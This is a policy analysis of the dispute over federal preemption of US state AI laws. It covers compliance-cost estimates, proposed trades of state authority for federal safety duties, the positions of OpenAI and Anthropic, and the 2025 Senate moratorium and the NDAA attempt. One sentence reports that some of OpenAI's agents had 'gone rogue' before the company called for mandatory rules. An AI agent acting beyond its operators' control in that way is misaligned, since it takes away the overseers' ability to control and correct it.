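The Chamber of Commerce has published more concrete figures, though they concern laws on how AI is used. Crenshaw and Richards cite a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, that Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination would eliminate 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output in the state by 2030. The Chamber then used an economic model to estimate the effects of applying the law nationwide, and found losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP.

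These losses follow largely from the institute's projection that the law would make Colorado 1 percent less productive. If that projection is too high, so is the national result. The Chamber also modeled the same strict law in every state, so its result may be a reason to oppose Colorado's approach, but it doesn't measure the cost of differences between state laws. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can compare the projection with the law's actual effects.

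In the Chamber's small-business survey, 65 percent of owners said they worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would use AI less if they faced rules like those of Colorado and California. These answers show real concern, but people are often bad at predicting how they will react to a regulation. The Chamber also puts the cost to a small business in California at nearly $16,000 a year, but that total includes privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as rules on algorithms, so only some of it comes from AI law.

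None of these figures measures what a frontier developer spends to comply with SB 53 or what it would save under a single national rule. The Chamber and CCIA both have an interest in high cost estimates, and defenders of the state laws have an interest in low ones. Audited accounts or a study by economists with no stake in the outcome would be better evidence than either side's projections.

### Evidence that would settle the question

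The best test of how much additional state frontier laws cost developers begins in January 2027, when large developers with a year's experience of California's law must start to follow New York's and most of Illinois'. If developers disclosed their compliance spending for 2026 and 2027, the increase would show roughly how much the second and third states add. They would need to exclude spending on European rules and on safety work they were already doing. From 2028, audit fees in Illinois should provide another measure of the cost.

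The laws could slow development as well as raise costs. If they do slow it, companies should be able to name models they released late, features they dropped or engineers they moved from research to compliance. Developers could give Congress any commercially sensitive details in confidence.

For laws on uses, economists could compare how quickly businesses take up AI in states with and without a particular law, before and after it takes effect. They would have to adjust for the tendency of states with many technology companies to pass more technology laws. It would also help to know how many products companies keep out of particular states, and whether insurers charge more to cover AI there. If businesses in regulated states fell behind similar businesses elsewhere, CCIA would have evidence for the step its estimate now assumes. If they kept pace, most of the $561 billion would disappear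 from the estimate.

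## The case for trading state authority for federal safety rules

Some people who worry about advanced AI would let Congress override state laws on frontier AI if it enacted real safety duties in return. They agree with defenders of the state laws that blocking those laws without replacing them would be dangerous, and with supporters of a national rule that frontier AI is mostly a federal matter. They disagree among themselves about how strong the federal duties should be and how much state law to give up in exchange.

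### The argument from federal capacity

Charlie Bullock, of the research group Institute for Law & AI, has made the most detailed case for federal rules from within the AI safety camp. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues as follows:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, serious regulation will probably be necessary.
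3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do the regulating, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and is the only body that can realistically be trusted with complex national security work.
4. An agency cannot build up the necessary competence in days or months.
5. The federal government should therefore start building it now.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) develops the fourth step. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will start too late. Preparation costs mostly public money and barely burdens companies, so Winter and Bullock would accept even a 95 percent chance that it is wasted. They don't want heavy regulation yet, because early rules often become outdated. For example, personal computers soon made most of Congress's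 1992 law on home taping obsolete.

Bullock cites the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable model as evidence of urgency. He says the controls in effect forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but he objects that officials seemed unprepared and improvised with powers designed for other things, without due process for the company.

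Bullock also expects rules like the existing state ones to be more effective in the hands of a federal agency. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general framework, and he sees no realistic way for the state to demand a better one. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents, license auditors and revoke their licenses. In Illinois, where developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete for business by being undemanding.

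None of these five steps requires preemption. Congress could fund a federal agency, give it rules to enforce and leave the state laws alone. Preemption would be a concession to win votes. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, pointed out that Republicans who wanted preemption would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, so they would have to offer them something. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, also concludes that preemption will require a bipartisan deal. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to Lau and colleagues, so they will need at least four Republican votes and, unless they can override a veto, President Trump's agreement.

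### Three proposals for a bargain

Bullock wants the scope of preemption to match the scope of the federal rules. The strictest form of this is one-to-one preemption. He bases his argument on the history of electricity regulation. Cities regulated electricity at first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress intervened in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. He thinks nobody could have worked out the right division of authority a few years after the technology was invented, and that the same is true of AI.

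Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposed displacing a wider range of state laws in *Be It Enacted*, a plan he published in autumn 2025. About a week later, *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, called for a similar trade with stronger federal duties. Leicht wanted the safety rules to be "narrow and strong" and the preemption somewhat broader.

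| | Federal duties | State laws displaced | Duration of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock | Could include incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection | Those on the subjects Congress regulates | Perhaps two years |
| Ball | Developers publish how they limit frontier risks and how widely used models should behave | New laws aimed at developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health | Three years, though the federal duties would be permanent |
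| Leicht | At least light testing before release, or basic regulation of the companies themselves | Frontier laws and some others likely to create a burdensome patchwork | Not specified |

Ball's frontier duties depend on a company's research spending rather than its revenue, so they would cover Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release no public product until it reaches "superintelligence" and might not meet a revenue test before then. But the duties resemble SB 53's, since developers would choose and describe their own precautions. Leicht thought this offered safety groups too little. They already had SB 53, and he thought the risk of losing it was too small to make them break with their allies for a federal version.

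Leicht's own argument is about political timing. He expected that as AI entered daily life, voters would care most about jobs and children, and the groups representing those concerns would have little reason to fight for frontier rules. The 2025 moratorium had united them with safety groups only because it threatened the laws each group supported. He also expected Leading the Future, a political committee with an initial $100 million, to frighten lawmakers away from safety groups. He advised both sides to settle before the 2026 elections and to begin negotiating in private. Organizations that could not openly support the deal could voice mild reservations while telling congressional offices they would not fight it. Parents' groups and unions that had helped to pass state laws would have good reason to resent this if they found out.

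Events have supported only part of Leicht's forecast. He doubted that alarming incidents would do much for frontier safety policy, but according to Bullock, Representative Lori Trahan said the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support a federal bill. He also expected the chances for frontier policy to shrink after the elections, but about two weeks after the vote, Trahan proposed terms more favorable to state laws than those in her July bill. His warning about money looks more accurate. The New Republic reports that Alex Bores, who championed New York's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary after AI-affiliated committees spent millions against him.

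### Licensed verifiers

Putting fewer technical details in the statute could also help keep federal rules from becoming outdated. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, wants the law to set one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Competing private organizations licensed by the government would decide how to test for compliance and could improve their methods as the science advanced. An organization whose work failed in practice would lose its license.

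This could keep the tests current, but verifiers might face the same pressure to be lenient that Bullock expects in Illinois. The plan therefore depends on a government office that notices poor work and is willing to punish it. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 as the most complete federal framework yet for verification, but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Bullock similarly complained that under the June draft, a developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records might not have to act on the auditor's findings.

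### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI has changed its position more than Anthropic has. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws and offered only a voluntary framework in return. According to Fortune (2025), the framework would have set no rules but would have given companies a single "front door" to the government.

By June 2, 2026, OpenAI was proposing federal obligations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption "far more fully" than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors that the rules would need. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* encouraged states to create a national standard in practice by passing matching laws, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

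On September 9, after some of its own agents had gone rogue, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports. In the company's announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to act before it adjourned and to cover only the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. Until Congress acted, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar", and OpenAI would support them.

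This is a clear move from voluntary to mandatory rules, but OpenAI's position on preemption is less clear. Lehane hoped Congress would eventually write the states' common safeguards into federal law, and said harmonizing requirements did not mean freezing them. He did not say whether a state could require more once that law passed.

Anthropic has accepted preemption in principle since at least 2025, but it no longer treats disclosure rules alone as enough in return. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ten-year moratorium in 2025, he suggested that states adopt narrow disclosure rules that would give way to a later federal standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. On June 10, 2026, the company urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state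 AI laws* (2026) adds that Anthropic wanted independent safety tests for the most powerful models. The Institute for Security and Technology likens the proposed testing to the Federal Aviation Administration's.

### What safety groups say they would accept

Bullock predicts that if a federal bill clearly displaced only the state frontier laws, an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral. He cites no survey, and few organizations have publicly said what terms they would accept.

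The Alliance for Secure AI comes closest to this position. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said in a June 2026 article carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He rejected the draft Great American AI Act by that test, although he liked its attention to catastrophic risk and its system of outside verification. He also told the Washington Examiner that states "should continue to lead on AI protections" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). In August, the group's senior policy manager argued in Fortune (2026) that a federal framework would provide needed clarity.

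Americans for Responsible Innovation paid for advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". The advertisements don't show what the group would accept in exchange for such a ban. Neither Encode nor the Secure AI Project appears to have published its terms. This may be tactical, since a group that states its terms early weakens its bargaining position and worries its allies.

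Other critics object mainly to how little Congress would provide. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the White House's March 2026 decision to seek legislation but rejected its plan because it would override the most important state laws and replace them with "essentially nothing". The Center for American Progress accepts that preemption can be appropriate, and notes that well-designed examples are narrow and often come with strong federal rules. These statements are compatible with Bullock's prediction but don't establish it.

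It is also hard to test because people disagree about what counts as a narrow trade. Bullock thinks the June draft would displace many laws besides the frontier ones. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to him, argues that the draft is "extremely narrow" because it covers only the development of AI models, not the products built on them. If that is right, safety groups opposed something close to the bargain Bullock says they would take, though they may have read the draft as broadly as he did.

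The FRONTIER Act came closer to one-to-one preemption in July by limiting preemption to state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising it. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that preempting the states "should give us all pause" because the states were leading the thinking on AI regulation.

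### The case against a trade

One danger is that the federal agency will do its job badly. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department would have overseen the rules. Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns and had not publicly changed his mind by July 2026. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said that without federal workers to enforce it, the bill was "just words on paper".

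Bullock replies that even a poorly run program would leave legal powers in place for later officials who take the risks seriously. That is a good reason to pass a federal law, but a weak one for giving up state laws immediately. The states would lose their rules on the first day, while a working federal replacement might take years. Congress could reduce this danger by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal rule took effect.

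Critics also fear that a bargain made in 2026 will be too weak for later models. States have passed frontier AI laws much more easily than Congress has. Bullock considers the laws states might pass from 2027 to 2029 more important than the ones a federal statute would displace now. This is the main reason he judges the June draft "net-negative" as written, though he calls it the best federal framework yet proposed.

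An expiry date helps, but companies could lobby to extend the preemption, and Congress would have less reason to write better rules once the industry had what it wanted. The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly a bill can become outdated. Its sponsors introduced it in July, and Lau and colleagues report that by November Trahan was planning to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

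Jeff Hauser, who directs the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, thinks supporters of a trade overestimate the industry's strength. He told The New Republic that AI companies had been "way more politically powerful a year ago", and objected to the idea that Democrats must give up one protection to win another. Trahan answers that the FRONTIER Act preserves state power to protect children and enforce civil rights, consumer and privacy laws. Her November proposal, which would let more protective state laws stand, suggests that waiting improved the terms. But Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and the better terms will only help if the bill can pass.

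Waiting also has a drawback, because Bullock expects the executive branch to keep handling dangerous models case by case, as it did with Fable, if Congress passes no statute. His argument is persuasive for a trade in which working federal rules replace state rules on the same subjects, but much less so for Leicht's broader version, in which states would also give up laws on subjects Congress had not addressed.

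Those who want states to act, those who want one national rule, and those who would trade state authority for federal safety rules disagree on five questions. The first is whether Congress will replace the state laws it removes. The second is how much the President can do to state laws on his own, which affects how badly his side needs a bargain. The third is whether the state laws reduce the risk of catastrophe or mostly produce paperwork. The fourth is which side voters support, and therefore which side gains by waiting. The fifth is how much state law a federal statute needs to displace to achieve its purpose.

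## How the Senate came to drop the ten-year moratorium in July 2025

The first serious attempt in Congress to remove state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. The chamber had been close to evenly divided a few hours earlier, so the margin overstates how widely senators opposed the moratorium.

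### A ban inside a budget bill

The moratorium began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Republican staff published the text on Sunday, May 11, two days before the committee was due to vote, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. Section 43201(c), quoted in Hung (2026), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The moratorium exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and, in the House version only, criminal laws.

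The committee approved the measure on party lines (Branch and Beller, 2025, *Buried in Congress's Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight*). On May 22 the House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214. The ban took up about 450 words of the bill. Some representatives who had voted for the bill later criticized its AI section (Tuquero, 2025).

A budget reconciliation bill offered a way around the filibuster. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. Everything in it must satisfy the Byrd rule, which bars provisions that do not affect federal spending or revenue, or affect them only incidentally. Any senator can object to such a provision, and it then takes 60 votes to keep it. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply.

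A ban on state laws spends no federal money, so it was clearly open to challenge under the Senate's Byrd rule. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who supported the ban, told Fortune (2025) in May that he was unsure it could survive Senate procedure. The rule allows a provision that is a "necessary term or condition" of some item of spending. House Republicans had placed the ban beside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its own AI and computer systems, but Lawfare found it hard to believe that this work required ten years without state AI laws. In 2021, the Senate parliamentarian ruled out a higher minimum wage on similar grounds, even though it would have changed the federal budget substantially.

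### Cruz ties the ban to broadband money

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a new version of the moratorium on June 5. Under this version, a state would have to pause its AI regulation to receive a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025). Cruz added the money to BEAD, the existing $42.45 billion broadband program. The Senate parliamentarian approved the arrangement on June 21.

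Senators then argued about which money a state could lose. Cruz said a state could lose only money from the new $500 million fund, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording put the whole program at risk. An equal share of the new fund would have been about $10 million per state, which a large state could easily give up to keep its laws. An equal share of the existing program would have been about $850 million.

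The parliamentarian reopened her review. Cantwell told Axios on June 26 that Republicans had been told the night before to rewrite the provision (Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025)). The next day the parliamentarian cleared it again, provided it applied only to the new $500 million, and Cruz declared the issue "settled".

The final text, as reproduced in the Congressional Record (2025), still let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepted new money and then broke the conditions. The clause did not limit this penalty to the new money. A state could avoid the risk by staying out of the new fund, as Cruz's side maintained, but Cantwell had good reason to think that a state that joined could lose more than it had gained.

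Arnold and Bullock (2025) raised another objection in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, arguing that the text would probably let a company sued under a state AI law use the moratorium as a defense in court. They wrote that a state's promise not to enforce its laws could be a condition of a grant, but a private company's right to block enforcement could not, because the company was not a party to the grant.

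The successive versions differed as follows:

| Version | Length | States affected | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, passed May 22 | Ten years | All | Laws that facilitate AI; criminal laws |
| Senate Commerce Committee, June 5 | Ten years | Those seeking the new money, by most accounts | Laws that facilitate AI |
| Revised Senate text, late June | Ten years | Those accepting the new money; risk to older grants disputed | Laws that facilitate AI; general laws that also cover other technologies |
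| Blackburn-Cruz amendment, June 29 | Five years | Same | Same, naming child safety, voice and likeness, but subject to a limit on the burden on AI |

The Center for American Progress argues instead that the June 5 version mentioned broadband money only in passing and would still have bound every state. It says Cruz made the link to funding explicit after the parliamentarian raised concerns.

### The compromise with Blackburn

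Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most outspoken Republican opponent of the moratorium. She worried about its effect on her state's ELVIS Act, which covers cloned voices, and on laws against child sexual abuse material, according to EPIC (2025). Before the final weekend, she had sent Majority Leader John Thune a letter asking him to remove the provision. Rand Paul of Kentucky and Josh Hawley of Missouri reportedly also signed it.

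On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on an amendment that cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It let states keep enforcing general laws, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". But the amendment protected these laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

Critics concentrated on those words. A coalition of more than 130 organizations pointed out that many of the laws were written to deal with problems that AI and algorithms had created, and so burden AI systems "by design". It also claimed that states would have to prove that the burden was acceptable. The amendment does not assign the burden of proof, but companies could have used the clause to challenge state laws in court. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*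 defended the amendment, arguing that it only added specific examples to an exception that already covered general laws.

The compromise would not have protected state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, then still before the legislature, would have fit none of the exceptions because it was not a general law: it imposes documentation duties specifically on AI developers. California could have enforced it only by refusing the new money.

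Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night. Axios (2025) reported that she said the language was unacceptable to "those who need these protections the most" and could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". When asked whether talks on the wording were continuing, her spokesperson said Blackburn now wanted the whole provision removed.

### The vote of 99 to 1

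By then the Senate was in a "vote-a-rama", a long session in which senators can force votes on one amendment after another. Cruz told the chamber that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He blamed outside interests, including China, Governor Newsom and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten.

Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested using a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment, cosponsored by Cantwell, to strike the moratorium. A voice vote would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn insisted on a roll call. At about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, Cruz joined every other senator except Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, in voting to remove the moratorium.

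The tally greatly overstates how many senators had opposed the ban. Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans for a majority. With three, the vote would have tied 50 to 50 and the amendment would have failed. After Blackburn backed out, a reporter counted three likely Republican opponents, and Cruz told him, "The night is young," according to the essay *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*.

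That count may have been slightly low. Besides the three senators linked to the letter to Thune, Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida as having concerns. Susan Collins of Maine later cosponsored Blackburn's amendment. If all six had joined a united Democratic caucus, 53 senators would have voted to strike the moratorium. But some were less firm than others, and as late as June 26, Hawley, who opposed the ban, had not decided whether to back an amendment removing it.

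Probably between 50 and 53 senators, therefore, originally opposed the moratorium. Most of the other Republicans seem to have been willing to accept one, and they changed sides only when it was losing. After Cruz withdrew the five-year version, they could vote only on the ten-year version already in the bill, and voting to keep it would have put them on record supporting a measure that was going to fail.

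The lopsided vote still shows that support for the ban was shallow. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and White House technology advisers also backed it. Yet only one senator, Tillis, voted to keep it. He gave no reason on the floor. He had already said he would vote against the entire bill, so he may have cared less than his colleagues about passing it quickly.

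### Who opposed the moratorium

The ban's wording covered much more than chatbots and frontier models. The Blackburn-Cruz amendment defined an automated decision system to include any computation that uses statistics to produce a score or recommendation that materially influences a human decision. That could have included software that ranks job applicants or sets credit limits, whether or not most people would call it AI.

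The AI safety groups wanted to keep states free to regulate frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation organized petitions, did press work, and published its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) on the budget texts on June 6. Encode's Adam Billen also worked on the campaign. The Institute for Law & AI supplied legal analysis that staff in either party could use. These groups had no large membership in any state, so their best route to senators was probably through congressional staff and better-known allies.

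Child-safety and consumer groups feared losing the laws that states had passed while Congress did nothing. The advocacy group Demand Progress organized more than 140 civil society groups against the moratorium, according to Obsolete. Parents whose children had died because of online harms wrote to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes her warning that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". This message could appeal to Democrats and to Republicans such as Blackburn.

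Unions were worried about jobs. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents more than 40,000 workers, objected that the moratorium would stop states from protecting people from automation in ports, warehouses and hospitals. The Writers Guild of America East told its members to call their senators on the day of the vote-a-rama. Both statements appear in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Unions usually have more access to Democrats, and Blackburn's amendment would need every Democrat's vote if the count was close. Like Hollywood's writers, Tennessee's recording artists had an interest in controlling AI imitations, and they were Blackburn's constituents.

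The moratorium would have stopped state attorneys general from enforcing existing laws, which gave them an institutional reason to object. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 of them opposed it. They came from both parties, so they could speak to Republican and Democratic senators about cases in their own states.

State legislators were defending their own work. MeriTalk reports that more than 260 of them signed a letter to Congress opposing the moratorium, and opponents came from all fifty states. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote Texas' AI law, complained directly to Senator John Cornyn and to Cruz's committee staff (Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025)), but Cruz kept pressing for a moratorium.

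Republican governors probably made it easier for Republican senators to oppose the moratorium. Seventeen governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former White House press secretary, opposed it because they would lose authority over their own states. They could raise the matter with senators from their own party without seeming hostile to Trump. After the vote, Sanders called the result a win for Republican governors and for the President's bill.

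Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the activist Mike Davis also objected to the moratorium, calling it "AI amnesty" for technology companies. The two men attacked it for hours on Bannon's program and asked listeners to call the Senate. Davis told The Verge, in a report that techyes reproduces, that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators. That averages only 90 contacts per senator, although calls concentrated on a few Republican offices could have had more effect. Bannon and Davis also offered Blackburn support if she abandoned the deal, and urged Trump's team to stay silent on the provision.

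### What the safety groups contributed

None of the speeches on Blackburn's amendment mentioned catastrophic risk. Blackburn talked about children, performers and authors, and complained that Congress had failed to pass online privacy laws. After the vote, Cantwell praised state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. This suggests that concern about frontier models did not persuade most senators, though a senator could have held that concern without mentioning it in a one-minute speech.

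The safety groups adapted their arguments to Blackburn's position. On June 30, Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked the compromise by raising her own concern, warning that "even the ELVIS Act" might fall under the moratorium. The Institute for Law & AI made a similar argument in a commentary on the amendment. It thought the new text had been drafted specifically to satisfy her but would probably fail to protect the laws she cared about.

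The timing makes it plausible that such criticism influenced Blackburn. Her concern for Tennessee's law explains why she opposed the ban and why Cruz had to bargain with her, but it does not by itself explain why she accepted a text on Sunday and rejected it on Monday. In between, lawyers and advocates argued that the burden clause undermined the protections she thought she had secured. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also reports that groups quickly attacked this loophole before she backed out.

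But the safety groups were only a few of the many making that argument. EPIC, Public Citizen and the coalition of more than 130 organizations all criticized the same clause that day, while Bannon and Davis offered political support. Blackburn might well have withdrawn even if no AI safety group had spoken. She may also have relied on the safety groups' legal analysis without saying so.

Their role in the dispute over broadband money is equally uncertain. Arnold and Bullock wrote their memo on June 26, after the parliamentarian had reportedly asked for a rewrite, so it could not have prompted her request. But they had discussed the same problem in an earlier commentary, and Democrats were raising it too.

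### The budget rules and the deadline

The Center for American Progress attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the awkward workarounds that the reconciliation rules required, rather than to near-unanimous opposition. The parliamentarian cleared the moratorium twice under those rules, but they forced Cruz to attach it to broadband money, which gave senators from states with poorly connected rural areas a new reason for concern. The rules also exposed it to an amendment that needed only a simple majority. But Blackburn's stated reasons for leaving the deal were about children, artists and conservatives, not broadband, so the rules are at most part of the explanation.

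The best explanation for how a narrow majority for dropping the moratorium grew to 99 votes is that Republicans wanted to finish the bill. Their leaders hoped to send it to Trump by July 4. Tillis and Paul planned to vote against it, which left room for only one more Republican defection, and leaders spent much of the night negotiating with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska over cuts to food aid and Medicaid, according to The Washington Times (2025). A fight over AI would have taken time and goodwill from those talks. Blackburn ended her speech by urging colleagues to pass the bill and go home for the holiday.

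Senators had another reason to drop the moratorium. The bill had to return to the House, which had passed the first version by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had since spoken out against the moratorium. Keeping it might have endangered the bill's tax cuts, which mattered much more to most Republicans. Without the moratorium, the bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House 218 to 214.

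The moratorium most likely failed because opposition from both parties made the vote close, Blackburn's withdrawal left Cruz without a compromise that could pass, and the deadline led nearly everyone else to give up. The deadline does not explain why the ban was already in trouble. Republicans in the same hurry could have adopted a five-year moratorium if Blackburn had kept to the deal. The safety groups helped strengthen the opposition and discredit the compromise, but no available evidence shows that they changed a particular senator's vote.

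### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Private vote counts from June 29 and 30 would be the most useful evidence. If at least four Republican senators were already firmly opposed before Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, her decision mattered less than it seems. If only two were, and others joined them after she withdrew, her decision was probably decisive. The counts would also test Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily, which nobody can otherwise check because he withdrew it before a vote.

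Drafts and messages between Blackburn's and Cruz's offices could show whether she objected to the burden clause or to any moratorium. If Cruz offered to delete the clause and she still refused to support the moratorium, legal criticism of the wording was not her main reason. The critics probably mattered if she asked him to delete it and he would not. Her office's meeting records and call logs for June 30 could then show whether she first heard the criticism from musicians, safety groups or Bannon's allies.

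Knowing what broadband officials told Republican senators from rural states would also help. If those senators opposed the ban only because it was tied to the $42.45 billion in broadband funding, the reconciliation rules did more than the coalition to defeat it. A similar ban in an ordinary bill would partly test this, because the Byrd rule would not apply. If that ban also failed, the way Cruz drafted the first one to fit the budget rules could not be the whole explanation, though an ordinary bill would also need 60 votes. Republicans tried again within five months, in the annual defense bill.

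## The defense bill and other attempts in Congress to block state laws

The second attempt became public on November 17, 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders wanted to use the annual defense bill, the NDAA, to block state AI laws. President Trump backed the plan on Truth Social the next evening, writing, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In July, he had let Senator Ted Cruz speak of his support for the moratorium instead of declaring it himself. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* suggested that Trump's open support might now persuade some Republicans who had opposed the earlier attempt.

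Scalise and David Sacks, the White House AI czar, led the effort. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) describes it as an attempt to stave off regulation in New York and California. At the time, California's SB 53 was due to take effect in six weeks, and New York's RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature.

### A clause without a published text

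The House and Senate had each passed a defense bill without preemption, so Scalise was trying to add it while negotiators merged the two versions. In *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, MacKenzie complained on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation that Scalise had released neither a text nor a summary.

Several drafts seem to have circulated. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) reports that some borrowed language from SB 53, while others proposed only limited preemption. A TechCrunch report, reprinted by BusinessGhana as *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, says negotiators also discussed letting states keep their authority over transparency and children's safety.

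These drafts could have had very different effects on the frontier laws. A clause that copied SB 53 might have applied California's rules nationwide, while one that spared transparency laws might have left SB 53 largely intact. A plain moratorium would have blocked SB 53 without replacing it. Critics who called the clause a moratorium were partly guessing, but they had good reason to object that Congress might soon vote on a text the public had not seen.

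### Opposition in both parties

Democrats objected immediately. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the clause "a poison pill". At a House hearing on chatbots on November 18, Representative Lori Trahan asked how Republicans could discuss the dangers to children while planning to ban state AI laws, according to Common Dreams (2025). Seven months later, she released a draft bill that combined preemption with federal duties for developers.

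The leaders of the armed services committees, who were negotiating the defense bill, did not want the clause either. Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, called it a giveaway to large technology companies. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House committee, objected that negotiators historically added outside material only when the "four corners" of the committees responsible for the subject agreed, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

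The four corners are the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber. The committees for AI were Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce, where the senior minority members were Democrats Maria Cantwell and Frank Pallone. Cantwell had cosponsored the amendment that removed the July moratorium. Pallone said at the November hearing that Congress had "no reason" to stop states from regulating AI harms when it had passed no similar law. Under the custom Rogers described, either of them could block the clause.

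Outside Congress, much of the July coalition came together again to oppose the preemption clause. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* lists state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Public Citizen's *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA* calls the defense bill "wholly distinct from tech regulation". *Bid to Block State AI Laws Escalates With NDAA Push*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that 36 state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the clause.

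Trump's support may have quieted at least one Republican, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had opposed the July moratorium. When Adams (2025), in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, asked Sanders's office about the new attempt, it praised Trump's leadership on AI and did not repeat her objection. Axios nevertheless listed her and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida among the conservatives who would be hard to persuade.

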